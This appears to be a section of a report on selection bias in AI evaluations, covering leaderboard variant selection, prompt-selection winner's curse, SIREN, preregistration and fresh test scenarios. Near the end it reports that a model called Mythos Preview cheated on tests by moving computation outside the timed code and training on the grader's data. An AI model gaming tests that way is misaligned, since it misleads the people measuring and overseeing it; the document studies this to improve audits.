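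A stricter safeguard is to keep some tests out of development and run them only on the final snapshot. But if the model fails, the developer will presumably try to fix the problem and test again, and the reserved tests then begin to guide training. The developer can limit this by deciding beforehand how many times to use them. If the developer allows five uses, each with new scenarios and a 1% error rate, the chance of any error across the five stays below 5%.

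### How much selection distorts published results

Some of the best measurements of this selection come from leaderboards, because outsiders can sometimes count the candidates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, before releasing Llama 4. The site did not require providers to publish every score. To measure the benefit of submitting more than once, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

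Each score had a margin of about 20 points in either direction. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would have scored about 20 points too high by luck alone. Real variants differ, so part of the gain from picking the best one comes from finding a better model.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* examines whether the top-ranked model is really the best. In simulations calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, the reported winner was the truly best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes multiple comparisons with the best, a method that compares each model with its strongest rival on the same prompts and drops the model only if a simultaneous interval shows that it is worse. The remaining set contained the truly best model at least 95% of the time, but it held between 8 and 35 models. Choosing the wrong model may make little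 difference when the leaders are nearly tied, but a developer whose model is one of 35 possible winners still cannot claim to have the best.

The leading scores are also too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the excess for 14 benchmarks. The method repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks from the benchmark, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on all the tasks. It then multiplies the average excess by √(m/N), where m is the number of tasks drawn and N the number in the benchmark, to convert it to the full sample size.

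The estimated exaggeration ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders among 173 models both scored 79.2%, with an estimated exaggeration of 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. When the researchers chose the leader on half of the tasks and checked it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it cannot correct for variants that a developer tested privately and discarded.

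Prompt selection has the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured it on three text-classification tasks with two small open-weight models, trying up to 100 prompts on 20 to 200 examples. With 100 prompts and 100 examples, the best prompt's score on one task was 8.8 points too high. The error grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

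The prompts were so similar that a pool of 105 to 111 behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Treating them all as independent overcorrected so much that it did worse than no correction. This is a reason to measure how much the candidates overlap while still counting them in p. An evaluator who kept the discarded prompts' scores on every example can add them to the multiplier bootstrap as extra columns, which accounts for the overlap.

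### What SIREN covers

SIREN, the method mentioned earlier for scoring tuned prompts, fixes the list of candidates before scoring them, so they can be counted. Zhang and colleagues let an automatic search try prompts on 100 training questions per subject and keep a shortlist of six or ten, after which no candidate may be added. SIREN then splits a separate pool of more than 1,000 questions in half ten times, each time weighting the candidates on one half and scoring them on the other.

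Each question can affect this estimate by changing a candidate's reported score or the weights. The multiplier bootstrap adds these two effects for each question, so it can simulate the estimate's error without rerunning the search.

The experiments used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. The winner's ordinary score overstated the reference value most for mathematics prompts found by random search. For those prompts, using the ordinary score to judge whether the tuned prompts beat the default gave the correct answer in 21 of 44 comparisons, while using SIREN gave the correct answer in 42.

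Most of this advantage appears to come from the reference, which uses SIREN's own weights. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score (from 0 to 1), so a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, and the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 comparisons. Picking the winner did little harm with a few similar candidates and over 1,000 questions the search had not used.

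The guarantee applies only after the shortlist is frozen. It does not cover a team that runs the search five times and reports the best outcome. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

### Registering an evaluation in advance

Evaluators can make p countable by fixing the list of behaviours before seeing any scores and depositing a dated copy, which is called *preregistration*. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but used it for a study with 60,112 scored runs. After registering the plan, Gringras realised that the questions meant to measure sycophancy did not test a safety property. Gringras kept them as a control and added a new sycophancy benchmark in a dated addendum, so readers can see what changed and when.

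Researchers can also choose the wording and scoring, so recording only the list of behaviours is not enough. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a fuller record, a single file with the predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts, stored in version control so that any edit leaves a trace. If the researchers later find a flaw, they leave the original file unchanged.

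A checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) adds a pilot measurement of how much repeated results vary, a hard cap on requests, and a rule fixing whether one measurement is a single call or several combined. If Mythos Preview had defined a measurement as the median of 20 runs, it could not have recorded one lucky run as a new best. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends setting the number of attempts beforehand for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that records whether a public, dated plan existed before the developers built the evaluation.

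Publishing the list early would let a developer train a model to do well on it. An outside evaluator can avoid this by first publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, then releasing the file with the results. The fingerprint proves that the file has not changed in between.

Registration also proves little if the model was already available, since the evaluator could have privately tried many versions of the analysis and registered the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper tests this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In the other, models judged which of two days of food records had fewer calories, and the second day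 was lower about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food records. In their registered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

Part of this success would occur on any new data. A false effect in the food task meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time over 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that level 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that manipulated prompts are specific to one model, but it shows that rerunning the registered analysis on new data removes most false effects. The protocol suits release audits because a developer can choose the metrics using its current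 model and register them before any snapshot of the next model exists.

### Logs, larger counts and fresh scenarios

A log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, lets the evaluator count the discarded candidates in p. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards publish every submitted score permanently and limit how many private variants a provider may test, for example to three at a time. The table shows how much full counting widens the band in an audit with 60 metrics, 2,100 scenarios and paired differences with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each row adds another set of choices to those above it.

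| Choices counted | p | Critical value | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metrics | 60 | 3.34 | 0.073 |
| 20 snapshots | 1,200 | 4.10 | 0.089 |
| 3 wordings of the scenarios | 3,600 | 4.35 | 0.095 |
| 2 judge models | 7,200 | 4.50 | 0.098 |

Counting 120 times as many candidates widens the band by only 35%, but leaving them out can greatly raise its failure rate. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 7,200 errors would exceed the narrower band's half-width of 3.34 standard errors in more than 99% of audits. The true failure rate is lower because errors are usually related across snapshots and rewordings.

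When nobody can count the candidates, as with behaviours invented while reading transcripts, the evaluator needs fresh scenarios. These restore coverage whatever happened earlier, as the untouched half of a split sample does. The evaluator must fix the wording, the judge and the snapshot before running the new scenarios, and must run them only once. An auditor who invented five behaviours could test them on 100 new scenarios with a critical value of 2.58, giving intervals that extend 0.26 points either way. The evaluator can also use new scenarios to check whether a snapshot merely learned the old ones, but not whether a model recognises tests in general.

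### "A fixed list stops auditors from finding the unexpected"

Nobody could have listed some of an audit's most important discoveries in advance. While checking Mythos Preview's transcripts, Anthropic found two kinds of cheating that it had not seen before in those tests. In one, the model moved computation outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the grader's data and trained a forecasting model on it. An evaluation restricted to a registered list of metrics might have recorded excellent scores in both cases without detecting the cheating.

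Registration separates the intervals that carry a guarantee from those that do not, and it does not have to restrict what auditors look for. Gringras's comparison of question formats, for example, began after the main experiment suggested that format might explain its largest effect. Gringras froze the design of the follow-up before collecting its data but still labelled the results exploratory.

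Many unexpected findings need no interval. One verified transcript proves that a model can cheat in a certain way, however many transcripts the auditor read to find it. Selection distorts claims about how often the behaviour occurs or whether it has become more common, but the auditor can test those claims later on fresh scenarios. If the behaviour is dangerous, the developer should act on the transcript immediately and measure the rate afterwards.
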